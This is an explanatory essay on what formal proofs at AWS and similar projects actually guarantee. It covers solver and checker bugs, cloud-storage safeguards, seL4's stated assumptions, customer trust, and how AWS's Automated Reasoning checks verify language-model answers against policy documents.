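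Lean requires a proof that every function finishes. While writing one of these proofs, the team discovered that the validator could run forever on certain inputs. Random tests had missed this bug and were very unlikely to find it, because such inputs are extremely rare.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed, including that one. The most worrying was in the Rust code for "in", the operator that determines whether a user belongs to a group. The tests missed it because the test generator never produced an input that triggered it. Good inputs are hard to generate. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5 percent of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false" and therefore tested very little. A new generator reduced that to 9.7 percent.

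Cedar's theorems are therefore evidence about the production code only to the extent that the comparison is thorough. The authorization engine's code is more closely linked to its proofs because it is translated from the verified source. That link still depends on the translator, which AWS wrote for the purpose and has tested but not proved correct.

### Bugs in the checker

SMT solvers are large programs, and researchers look for bugs in them by fuzzing, or running them on many generated inputs. It is hard to know the right answer for each input. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020), Winterer, Zhang and Su build new formulas from old ones whose answers they know. For example, "x > 5" and "y < 2" can each be true, and they share no variables, so they can be true together. If z stands for x + y, we can replace x with z − y and get "z − y > 5 and y < 2". This formula must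 still have a solution, such as y = 1 and z = 7, so a solver that reports it as unsatisfiable has a bug. In four months the method exposed 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, 29 of which affected soundness. AWS has used both solvers in Zelkova.

A false "unsatisfiable" is the dangerous kind of error, because the tool reports it as a proof. As with cvc5 and MonoSAT, the remedy is a certificate, a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the formula "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5", it could have three steps:

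1. Since a is not at least 3, the second part of the formula requires a to be at least 5.
2. Any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3.
3. So a is at least 3, which contradicts the first part.

The solver may search for a long time to find these steps, but the checker only has to confirm that each one follows. A bug in the search therefore can't get a false proof accepted unless the checker has a bug too.

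Certificates do not cover the translation of a program or policy into a formula. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a compiler. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers, and a compiler turns them into C. Proving the compiler correct would have taken years, so Scott and colleagues instead spent just under a year building a tool that tries to prove each compiled program equivalent to its source. The tool exposed several compiler bugs, including one that made a function for finding a number's sign return 1 for zero instead of 0.

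The checker's bugs can also be much more mundane. None of the tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was in the part that reasons about proofs. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the error count. If the prover crashed, the count was still zero and the crash message came after it, so the tool accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. This happened in practice because the developers had packaged the prover with incompatible libraries that made it crash. If the build tool had required a certificate, the crash would have stopped the build.

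### Settings a tool could not read

Cloud checks can also wrongly treat "no answer" as a pass. AWS's Trusted Advisor warns customers about risky settings, including storage buckets open to the public. In 2025, researchers at Fog Security found that certain settings could prevent it from inspecting a bucket, and that it then failed to flag the bucket even if anyone on the internet could read it. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Trusted Advisor flaw allowed public S3 buckets to go unflagged*, AWS fixed the problem in June 2025 and emailed customers. Fog Security's founder, Jason Kao, thought the emails understated the severity, and his own test account never received one.

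AWS's *Reported GuardDuty Finding Issue* (2023) describes a similar gap in GuardDuty, a threat-detection service. Both services use Zelkova, but a solver can't analyse settings that the service can't read. The software that collects the settings is part of the trusted base, like the monitoring systems that feed Alibaba's verifier Hoyan.

S3 Block Public Access avoids this mistake by treating a bucket as public when the solvers time out. AWS now documents the same approach for Trusted Advisor's bucket check, which gives a red alert if the tool lacks permission to read a policy or cannot evaluate it for another reason.

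### Automation that interferes with itself

On 19 October 2025, programs suddenly could not connect to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. To reach the database, a program looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. One automated component, the Planner, regularly draws up new plans for these addresses, and three independent copies of another, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong:

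1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true at the time. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan with its own outdated one.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting plans that were many generations old, including the one that was now in force.

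This removed every address for the database's main entry point in the region. It also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to step in.

AWS does not mention any proof about this automation in its account, so the outage is not evidence that a proof failed. But a proof could have missed the problem. An engineer who models the check and the update as a single step can prove that an old plan never replaces a newer one, even though other things can happen between the two in the real system. Verdi's developers made a related mistake when they assumed that a crash could not interrupt their disk operations halfway. Model checking is well suited to finding such errors if the model allows for the delay between the check and the update.

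The database was back in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. One reason was that the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases on them, and it needs a lease on a server to start new virtual machines there. It had so many leases to renew that the work timed out before it could finish. A specification of which values each component should return would not have ruled this out. AWS's support site had a different problem. It had a fallback in case a system with account data failed to respond, but that system returned invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

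### Changes after the proof

Developers must rerun a verified program's proofs after every change, and the proofs may fail even if the program is still correct. Dafny uses SMT solvers, whose search for a proof can change after an edit to unrelated code or a tool upgrade. While AWS was building the authorization engine, most changes broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days.

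In response, the team ran all proofs in one standard environment and measured how much the solver's effort varied when they changed only its random seed. They also rewrote the most fragile proofs to rely less on the solver's search. The module that handles text grew from 800 lines to 1,200, almost all of them proof, but the number of fragile proof obligations in the project fell from 41 to 4.

A broken proof does no harm if engineers repair it before shipping the code. But it also gives them a reason to switch checks off, and in libcrux the developers had left slow checks disabled.

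A harmful change may also break no proof. IronFleet's specification does not require servers to carry out each request only once. Networks can duplicate packets, and clients resend requests that appear lost, so a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code did filter out duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues removed the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness does not include this requirement. They added a comment to the code saying so. Without such a comment, a programmer who later removed the filter could easily have concluded from the successful verification that the change was safe.

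Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to find such gaps by disabling pieces of the code at random and reporting changes that still pass verification. For the functions involved in IronFleet's filter, it took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average.

### Isolating one customer from another

Bugs around the verified part matter less if that part alone controls whatever needs protection. AWS designed its Nitro Isolation Engine this way. Several customers' virtual machines often share one physical computer, managed by a program called a hypervisor. The engine is a small Rust component that handles all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it, so a bug elsewhere should not expose a customer's data.

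In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced about 260,000 lines of models and proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The confidentiality theorem states that if two situations differ only in one virtual machine's private data, an outsider cannot tell them apart whatever the engine then does, except through information the machine is permitted to release. A second theorem states that operations on one machine leave another's private state unchanged.

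Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". The scope in AWS's 2026 statement is narrower. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four properties:

- the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine
- functional correctness
- the absence of runtime errors
- memory safety

Saidi says that the verification currently covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and that AWS will extend it to the engine's other major security components. The engine may have gained features since the first announcement, or the first wording may have been too broad. The 2026 wording is safer to rely on.

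Saidi also states that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. The proofs depend on more than one checker, too. Mulligan's team used two further tools, Iris and Verus, to prove that the locks coordinating concurrent work are correct, and Parno (2026) confirms in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* that Amazon uses Verus for key components of the engine. Programmers write Verus specifications and proofs in Rust, and an SMT solver checks them, as Lattuada, Hance and colleagues explain in *Verus*. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, which would let them judge the specification.

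### What the proofs removed

The most impressive result in Fonseca and colleagues' study is that they searched specifically for protocol bugs in the three verified systems and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, three of them large and mature, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The unverified systems have far more features and users, so comparing total bug counts would be unfair, but the protocols are similar.

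Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. In ordinary code, a single mistake is enough to cause a failure. A verified component violates a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and an error in the specification or the checker hides it. Code outside the proof has no such protection, and 11 of the 16 bugs were found there, which fits this explanation.

Proofs have also made changes safer. During the shadow tests of the authorization engine, the team repeatedly rewrote parts of it for speed and proved each new version correct. None of these optimisations caused a mismatch with the old engine.

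AWS's *An unexpected discovery* gives another example from S3's index, the component that finds stored files. Engineers could not find the cause of a bug in the index for some time, although the system recovered from it automatically. They found the bug by writing a formal specification, then proved that no others of its type remained. Before this work, each change needed so much testing that the team released improvements to the index only about once a quarter. It now releases them every one to two months.

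## What did customers rely on, and what were they told?

Most AWS customers see a ticked box on a settings page or a list of findings, but never a proof. A customer who feels safe because of what she sees may be trusting the mathematics, AWS as a company, a default setting she never changed, or simply the result on the screen. Published evidence rarely shows which of these it is, and most of that evidence comes from AWS or from companies that sell security products.

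### One named customer

The most detailed testimony comes from Dan Peebles, then lead cloud security architect at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, whom AWS quotes in the blog post *How AWS uses automated reasoning to help you achieve security at scale*. Peebles says the firm's security experts encode their understanding once and then apply it mechanically to every relevant policy, which avoids slow and error-prone human reviews and gives the firm "high confidence in the correctness and security of our IAM policies".

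Bridgewater relied on proofs, but its own experts wrote the specifications, which AWS had concluded most customers would never do. AWS also chose the statement for a promotional post that names no other customer. *One-Click Formal Methods* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2019), written entirely by people at AWS, says that Zelkova's outside users range from the financial industry to compliance regulators, but gives no names or numbers.

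The billion solver calls a day are weak evidence that customers trust Zelkova, because AWS's services make these calls automatically, for example when somebody saves a policy. The number reflects how widely AWS has built Zelkova into its products, and many of the people Zelkova protects have probably never heard of it.

### The effect of a default

Surveys of real cloud accounts are better evidence, because they record how customers have actually configured their storage. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) covers thousands of organizations that use the company's monitoring products:

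| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets covered by Block Public Access | 73% | 79% |
| S3 buckets that are effectively public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Azure storage containers that are effectively public | 5% | 2.6% |

Datadog thinks the rise in coverage is probably due to wider awareness and to AWS's decision to turn the feature on for buckets created since April 2023. Both columns date from after that decision, so they don't compare coverage before and after it. An undated, probably earlier Netskope analysis of 1,143 AWS accounts found that more than 58 percent of buckets lacked the feature. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, by a Datadog researcher, reports that adoption "is plateauing" (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025).

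Coverage rose by six percentage points in a year, yet the share of public buckets hardly changed. If the newly covered buckets had been a random selection of the uncovered ones, the public share would have fallen to about 1.2 percent. The feature therefore seems to have spread mainly to buckets that would have been private anyway. It may still be useful, since some buckets are public on purpose, such as those that hold a website's images, and the accidents that a default prevented don't show up in a survey.

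A safe default can do a lot of good without any proof behind it. Microsoft began to block public access on new Azure storage accounts in November 2023, and the share of public containers fell by almost half. Azure's setting turns off all anonymous access, so it needs no solver to interpret a policy. Zelkova adds the ability to distinguish a policy that admits one partner company from one that admits the whole world. Without that ability, AWS would probably have had to block the partners too, and more customers would have turned the setting off.

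The harm from the remaining public storage is uncertain. ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* (2025) cites an estimate by the security company Tenable that 9 percent of publicly accessible cloud storage holds sensitive data. If the same share applied to Datadog's buckets, about one bucket in 750 would be public and hold sensitive data. This figure is rough because the two companies study different customers and Tenable's estimate is not specific to S3.

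Block Public Access also protects only S3. Orca Security's *2025 State of Cloud Security Report* (2025) found that 38 percent of organizations with sensitive data in databases had exposed those databases to the public. Many attackers don't need a faulty policy. In 2024 Datadog found that most cloud incidents began with stolen passwords or keys. A stolen key works for a thief just as it does for its owner, so the thief can copy the files even though the proof that strangers have no access is still true.

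Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports on "data perimeters", rules that reject requests from outside trusted accounts or networks even when the credentials are valid. Customers have to design these themselves. In 2026, 55 percent of organizations had one, up from 40 percent a year earlier, but the count includes any organization with a relevant condition in a single policy. Only 2.3 percent used service control policies, which can enforce such a rule across many accounts. The report no longer gives the coverage of Block Public Access, which had reached almost four fifths of buckets in 2024. That figure counts buckets rather than organizations, but the gap suggests that customers depend heavily on what the provider switches on for them.

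### What the designers credit

*One-Click Formal Methods* offers an explanation for why formal methods had made little headway in industry after fifty years of research. Suppose the owner of a photo-sharing website wants to prove that its thumbnail service can reach only the photo store. If the site ran on the company's own machines, she would need a model of the firewalls, file permissions, database passwords and encryption keys, which somebody would have to write by hand and update with every change. On AWS, one policy language governs access to all the parts, and the policy is already machine-readable because AWS enforces it. The provider can also spread the cost of a good tool over very many customers.

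AWS's engineers credit the later growth to Access Analyzer's design: customers can turn it on with one click, and it reports findings without requiring them to write specifications, uses the ordinary vocabulary of access policies, and rechecks continuously. Nobody tested these four choices separately, and AWS was building Zelkova into more of its own services over the same years, which would have raised the load anyway. But Krishnamurthi and Nelson, who are outside Amazon, make a similar observation about specifications. Writing about teaching, they value tools such as Alloy because a user can write a small part of a specification, click "Run" and explore the result before stating any property to prove.

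In June 2025, AWS extended the service with internal access findings, which list the users and roles inside a company that can reach a given bucket, database table or database snapshot. This fills much of the gap that left an intern's access to the payroll unreported. In *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (IT Brew, 2025), Karen Haberkorn, the AWS product director for identity, said that the customer knows "what access is intended", while the tool shows where access paths exist.

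Outside such products, formal methods are still little used. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods: From Academia to Industrial Practice*, see "no real change in industrial software development" despite many individual successes. Wayne, a specialist in formal specification, writes in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that even most people who build high-assurance software, such as medical devices, do not use them. One obstacle, he writes, is that programmers must first write down what "correct" means. These are the judgements of experienced specialists, and they explain the low use less reliably than a representative survey of programmers who don't use formal methods would.

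### Why Amazon's engineers adopted proofs

Amazon's engineers had a reason to want proofs that customers lacked, because proofs made it safer to change the code. In the post *An unexpected discovery*, Cook of AWS writes that verified code often runs faster than the code it replaces. Some of the bug fixes made during a proof speed up the code. More importantly, engineers will try a risky optimization if they can use a proof to check that they haven't broken anything. In the authorization engine, for example, they sped up text matching and removed unnecessary memory use and repeated computation. Before Amazon had such proofs, an optimization to its cryptographic code often needed months of review.

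AWS accounts differ on the size of the gain. Cook gives 50 percent for the authorization engine, while the later paper on the engine reports a threefold improvement. The two figures may measure different versions or different things. A team rewriting fifteen-year-old code for speed would also expect some gain without any proof, and AWS has no unverified rewrite to compare with. Microsoft's verified cryptographic code was faster than the old code in some cases and slower in others. There is stronger evidence that proofs let engineers release changes more often, because in the case of S3's index the proof directly replaced a slow check.

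Chong, Cook and colleagues (2020) describe proofs about AWS's C code, including boot loaders and encryption code, and report that developers increasingly write their own formal specifications, a job that specialists had done. Cook told All Things Distributed that customers ask for this work "and thus it gets funded", and he said this had not been true at his previous employers. In *An unexpected discovery* he adds that the more AWS can prove about its infrastructure, the more attractive the cloud becomes to security-minded customers. It's hard to tell from these remarks whether customers asked for proofs or for security in general.

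### A student's dissent

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk at the cloud-security practitioner conference fwd:cloudsec, says in its abstract that automated reasoning and formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker, an undergraduate researcher at UCLA and an intern at a security start-up, had built a simplified version of Zelkova from AWS's original paper. The abstract still encourages companies to adopt tools like Zelkova, so the objection is only to the effort of getting formal guarantees.

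In an example from AWS's blog post on Zelkova, a customer wants to keep one account out of a bucket and writes a statement that allows everyone except that account, which lets in the rest of the world. AWS's *Security best practices for Amazon S3* advises customers to look for policies that name "*", meaning anyone, as the permitted identity. Zelkova flags the customer's policy, but a search for "*" can miss it because the policy opens the bucket by excluding one account.

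The student could reply that a scanner needs only one more rule, "warn about any allow statement that works by exclusion". Another rule would catch the "ForAllValues" trap. If customers keep making the same few dozen mistakes, a good list of rules would catch almost all of them. AWS's data gives this some support, since policies that need its most specialized solver are very rare. But somebody has to think of each rule, and AWS keeps adding features that policies can use. AWS could settle much of the question by running a good scanner and Zelkova on the same million policies and publishing how often the scanner was wrong, but its papers on Zelkova concentrate on speed.

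The value of a guarantee also depends on how the check's result is used. If the tool only warns engineers, missing one policy in ten thousand may be tolerable. But Block Public Access makes decisions automatically, and customers who have switched it on have less reason to check for themselves, so a miss could go unnoticed for years. The dissent is therefore more convincing for advisory tools than for tools that act automatically.

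The talk also complained that some customers had no direct access to Zelkova, and that its basic operation, comparing two policies, made broad requirements hard to express. These complaints were easier to confirm. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* explains that AWS later opened the engine to customers. One check, CheckNoNewAccess, fails if an edited policy grants anything that the old version did not. The old policy serves as the specification, so customers don't need a separate one, but any mistake in the old policy also passes. Another check takes a list of critical permissions that developers must not grant.

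### Marketing claims and their limits

On its provable-security page, AWS promises "higher assurance", a modest claim, and writes that its features "help ensure" a result. Some of its more specific phrases need qualification. The first three in this table come from that page, and the last comes from *Using provable security to enhance IoT*, an AWS white paper that the company now marks as historical.

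| AWS's wording | What a customer also needs to know |
|---|---|
| Objects "never have public access, now or in the future" | A policy open to 16.7 million internet addresses can count as "not public", and an administrator can switch the feature off |
| Access Analyzer covers "all public and cross-account access paths" | It works from the policies attached to resources, and somebody has to review the findings |
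| The "provably correct" policy language Cedar | The proofs are about a model in Lean, and AWS tests the production code against that model |
| Access controls are "operating as intended" | The software can compare a policy only with a stated or built-in rule, not with what the customer had in mind |

The provable-security page lists no assumptions, but AWS has published most of these limits elsewhere. D'Antoni and colleagues explain the threshold for internet addresses in a research paper, and the S3 documentation gives the number. AWS's *What is Access Analyzer* states that the service analyses resource-based policies and that customers decide whether the access it finds is intended and safe. In *An unexpected discovery*, Cook writes that automated reasoning does not achieve perfection, because a proof may wrongly assume, for example, that compilers and processors have no bugs.

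The boldest line is in the blog post that quotes Bridgewater: "Other techniques guess and check, but Zelkova knows." AWS also tells customers in the post that they no longer need to think about what questions to ask, although a person must still decide which access is acceptable. Its statement that a policy restricting access by internet address is not public is misleading, because under the counting rule a policy restricted to a quarter of all IPv4 addresses is still public. AWS updated the post in January 2025, after D'Antoni and colleagues had published the rule, but changed only a product name.

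Cook's post also describes AWS as "the first and only cloud provider to use automated reasoning at this scale". Microsoft reports more than five billion solver queries a day for its network checks alone, so the claim is true only if "scale" means something narrower.

AWS's engineers know that the service is hard to explain. In the abstract of a talk, Dunham, who leads the team responsible for Zelkova, promised to discuss how its service level agreements differ from those of services without automated reasoning, and how to "build trust with prospective customers". The provider of an ordinary database can usually promise an answer within a set time, but there is always a chance that a solver won't return one. Customers should know before they buy what the service does when that happens.

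### Proofs that outsiders can rerun

Customers with enough skill can check some of Amazon's proofs themselves by downloading them, running them and reading their assumptions. Chong and colleagues put all the proofs in their paper on GitHub. The white paper on connected devices describes proofs that parts of the operating system FreeRTOS use memory safely. AWS's tools recheck these proofs at every code change. The proofs in both cases cover the same code that other people use.

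Zelkova's solver, cvc5, is open source, and the published papers were detailed enough for a student to build a simplified version. But AWS translates policies into formulas inside its own service, and customers receive only the verdict. They can test a verdict of "public" by trying to read the bucket from outside, but they have no comparable test for "not public", because even after many refused requests, a different one might succeed.

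Publishing a proof lets outsiders check it, though it does not ensure that anyone will. Two failures described earlier show why this matters. Because libcrux's build settings were in a public repository, outsiders were able to discover that the settings skipped some of its proofs. Fog Security could find Trusted Advisor's blind spot only by experimenting with its own buckets.

### seL4's list of assumptions

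The best public disclosure comes from a project outside the cloud companies. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls their access to memory. Its developers have machine-checked proofs that the kernel behaves as its specification describes. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they list in ordinary technical language what those proofs take for granted:

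- About 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors are correct, and so is similar code for other processors.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The developers found every condition needed for the kernel's own use of virtual memory. Here, they write, "you have to trust us".
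- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- For the proof that secrets stay secret, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The developers write that they know the last assumption is false, because the model does not cover leaks through timing. They also explain, for example, that a company using a device with direct access to memory must verify the driver too, or the proof does not carry over to its system. They add that the prover itself is much less likely to cause trouble than the items on the list.

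An episode from 2012 shows the value of such candour. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes how Murray and other seL4 researchers had proved that the kernel stops separate programs from passing information to each other through stored data. They warned that the proof could miss a piece of processor state that the kernel never reads and fails to clear. Within a month, a colleague found such a piece of state on the processor type for which they had verified the kernel. One program could have changed it and another could have detected the change. The team then began a further proof, using a fuller model of the processor, to search for others.

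The project also tries to stop customers from claiming too much. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, goes through a chain of false inferences. Someone who has downloaded seL4 may not have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only certain configurations. Someone who does have a verified configuration may have built an insecure system on top of it. And "verified" does not mean "zero bugs". Programmers who need more detail can find many of the machine assumptions in a named proof file, as contributors explain in the forum thread *Which code is verified?*

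AWS could publish a similar page for Block Public Access. It might state the threshold for internet addresses, the time limit and what happens after a timeout, which policies the check ignores, and whether a separate program checks the solvers' proofs. Most of this information is already in AWS's papers and documentation. The page would be harder to maintain than one for a kernel with numbered releases, because AWS updates its solvers and policy language without the customer doing anything.

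### What people think "proved secure" means

Even a good list of assumptions may not reach most readers. Murray and van Oorschot compare assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which people tend to discover after the disaster. They believe many non-experts take "proved secure" to mean safe against all possible attacks. Experts usually mean that the system is safe against an attacker with specified powers, provided the model is accurate.

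Murray and van Oorschot's evidence is a Google search from February 2018, which found more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "bug free" or "zero bugs". The project's own explanation that the proofs guarantee no such thing was the second result for "seL4 proofs". The count is only suggestive, because it also includes any pages that used those words to deny the claim. Few studies ask non-experts what they understand by "verified" or "proven", and Murray and van Oorschot did not run one. Without such studies, it's impossible to say how many AWS customers misread the company's claims.

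Experts also find such claims hard to interpret. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Few buyers of cloud services will spend that long studying the claims on a product page, so they have to rely on a short summary by someone who has read the theorem, and that person often works for the seller.

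### Proofs as audit evidence

Some certification schemes explicitly require formal work, and Murray and van Oorschot give two examples. The highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, requires a formally verified design. The US standard FIPS 140-2 requires a formal model as part of the design assurance for cryptographic modules. In both cases, an evaluator can examine the formal documents.

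Cloud customers are more likely to show an auditor the output of a tool. AWS Config, which continuously audits settings, has rules based on Zelkova, such as "s3-bucket-public-read-prohibited". A passing result is useful because it covers every request the policy could allow, and AWS can repeat the check automatically. But the auditor still needs to know what "public" means in the rule. If the company's standard is that only employees may read the file, a pass does not establish compliance, because the policy may also let a partner company read it.

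Murray and van Oorschot also suspect that some buyers choose verified products to limit their liability, whether or not they believe in the guarantees. A manager can defend the purchase as best practice if something goes wrong. The certificate is enough for that purpose, so the buyer has little reason to read the assumptions.

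## Can logic certify what a language model says?

Zelkova can analyse an access policy because the policy is already in a precise language. A staff handbook and a chatbot's answer about parental leave are both in ordinary English, so something has to translate them into logic before a solver can check the answer against the handbook. This step is called formalisation. AWS sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses language models for the translation and an SMT solver for the comparison. It previewed the service in December 2024 and released it in August 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models.

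### From a handbook to rules

A company uploads a document, and a language model turns it into a list of variables and a list of rules. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the variables include isFullTime, which is true or false, and tenureMonths, which is a whole number. Each has a description in English. One of the rules is:

if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

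*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how AWS's software handles longer documents. The software splits the text into passages. A language model then formalises each passage and repairs any rules with faulty syntax. Next, the software merges variables whose descriptions seem to mean the same thing. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report that a 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

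Somebody at the company should then check the rules, which the service also displays in plain "if … then …" English. A solver looks for contradictions between rules and generates scenarios that the rules allow, and the reviewer decides whether each scenario could really happen. As with Access Analyzer's findings, judging a concrete case is easier than writing or reading a specification. AWS also scores how much of the document the rules cover and how faithfully they represent it, and it links each rule to the sentences it came from.

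A second translation happens each time the chatbot answers a question. Several language models independently turn the question and answer into premises (the facts the answer relies on) and claims (the statements that are supposed to follow from them). Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether she can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true. This translation depends heavily on the variable descriptions. If the employee writes "2 years", a language model may not convert this to 24, so AWS advises companies to put the conversion in the description.

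A solver then checks whether the translations are logically equivalent, even if the formulas look different. A translation's confidence score is the share of language models that support it. Bayless and colleagues' system uses three language models and by default requires all three to agree.

### Seven possible results

To check the answer, the solver looks for a situation in which the rules and premises are true but the claim is false. For the employee with 18 months' service there is none, so the answer is valid. The solver also checks whether the claim could be true at all. Together with the cases in which translation fails, this gives seven possible results:

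| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises force the claim to be true | Full-time, 18 months, "you are eligible" |
| Invalid | The rules and premises force the claim to be false | Full-time, 18 months, "you are not eligible" |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | 18 months, hours not mentioned, "you are eligible" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |
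| Translation ambiguous | The language models disagree about the meaning | "Can they take leave?", where "they" is unclear |
| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the service's limits | A very long answer with hundreds of connected claims |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | A question about the weather |

The service has to rule out "impossible" before it can report "valid", because anything follows from a contradiction. A solver given the premises "full-time" and "not full-time" could prove both that the employee is eligible and that she is not.

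The parental-leave rule covers only people with more than 12 months' service and leaves everybody else's eligibility open. If the chatbot says that a full-time employee with three months' service is eligible, most people would call that answer wrong, but the solver returns "satisfiable". To get "invalid", the company needs a second rule that nobody else is eligible, since people often write "if" when they mean "only if". An and colleagues give nearly the same case as an example of an invalid answer, which is right only if the translation includes that second rule. Their version of the policy also requires "1+ year" of service instead of more than 12 months, so the two versions differ for someone who has worked exactly a year.

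The solver is most useful when rules interact. In Bayless and colleagues' main example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season and adds a 10 percent tax to whatever the visitor spends. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25 percent off. Each credit costs 60 cents and is worth a dollar, and visitors buy them in blocks of five. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can get in, and it says no.

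Without credits, the price is $22.50 plus the $10 fee, or $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents too much. With credits, the price before tax rises to $38.125, but she can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The solver found this solution and returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which she gets in and one in which she does not. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer valid because they assumed that credits could only make the visit more expensive. Both models are old, and a current one might well get it right, but the solver can find the solution without anyone having to think of the credits.

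### The fake doctor's note

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might validate the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". Suppose the school's policy contains the rule "if hasDoctorsNote, then maySubmitLate" but has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The translation into logic sets hasDoctorsNote to true and drops the word "fake". The claim then follows from the rule and the premise, so the solver correctly reports it as valid.

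AWS says the finding will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, and it tells developers to treat untranslated text as a warning. However, when an answer contains several claims, the overall result depends on AWS's ranking of results from worst to best, which omits "no translations". A program that reads only the overall result could therefore miss the warning.

The school can add a variable called noteIsGenuine, but another student may then have a genuine note about last month's illness, or about his brother's. Each gap is easy to close once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can list them all in advance. Access policies don't have this problem, because the engine that grants or refuses a request uses only the fields that the policy language defines. A teacher, by contrast, will notice the word "fake" in the student's sentence whether or not anyone has defined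 a variable for it.

The service also takes the premises as given. "Valid" means that the claims follow from the company's rules and the translated premises, which may be false. If an employee who has worked at the company for three months says she has worked there for 18, the answer "you are eligible" is valid. AWS states that the service checks exactly the text it receives and offers no protection against prompt injection, which is text designed to manipulate a language model.

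AWS says in its documentation that the translation step uses language models and "may contain errors", while the solver's step is mathematically sound if the translation is correct. The solver's part of the guarantee has no exceptions apart from bugs in the solver, but it depends on a translation whose reliability AWS can only measure statistically. The system described in *CPUNeSy* (2026) similarly verifies every step of a derivation, but for natural-language tasks it uses a language model to extract the facts, and the system's checks can leave some extraction errors unresolved.

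Using several language models catches a mistake only if they don't all make it. If all three models drop the word "fake", the confidence score is still 100 percent.

### What the 99 percent measures

Bayless and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They kept 349 correct answers and added 173 cases that the service should not approve. They made most of these by changing the correct answers: they removed a necessary condition, reversed the claim, or merged contradictory conditions. In 14 cases, the document did not answer the question at all. A language model wrote the rules for each document, and nobody corrected them. The paper reports these totals for 1,566 decisions, three for each case:

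| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 163 | 884 |
| Other cases | 13 | 506 |

The paper's main measure is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, which is 1 − 13/1,566, or 99.2 percent. A checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent. The paper calls this measure "soundness", although it is a rate rather than the logical property of that name.

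Other measures based on the same four numbers are much less impressive. The service approved only 15.6 percent of the correct answers. It classified 42.7 percent of all cases correctly, whereas approving every answer would have got 67 percent right. The important figure for a person who has just received an approved answer is the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 13 of 176, or about one in 14.

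An and colleagues defend their choice of measure by saying that AWS's customers, who run chatbots with thousands of interactions a day, want to know how likely a given request is to get a wrong approval. That is a sensible question for an operator, and the paper also reports the low approval rate. But the measure depends on the chatbot as well as the checker, because even a useless checker would score 100 percent if the chatbot never made a mistake. The later version of the paper, which has slightly more cases, reports similar results of 99.4 percent on the main measure and 169 of 1,131 correct answers approved. The only other system above 99 percent, LINC, scored 99.9 percent but approved just 6.6 percent of the correct answers and could not formalise 696 of the 1,689 cases.

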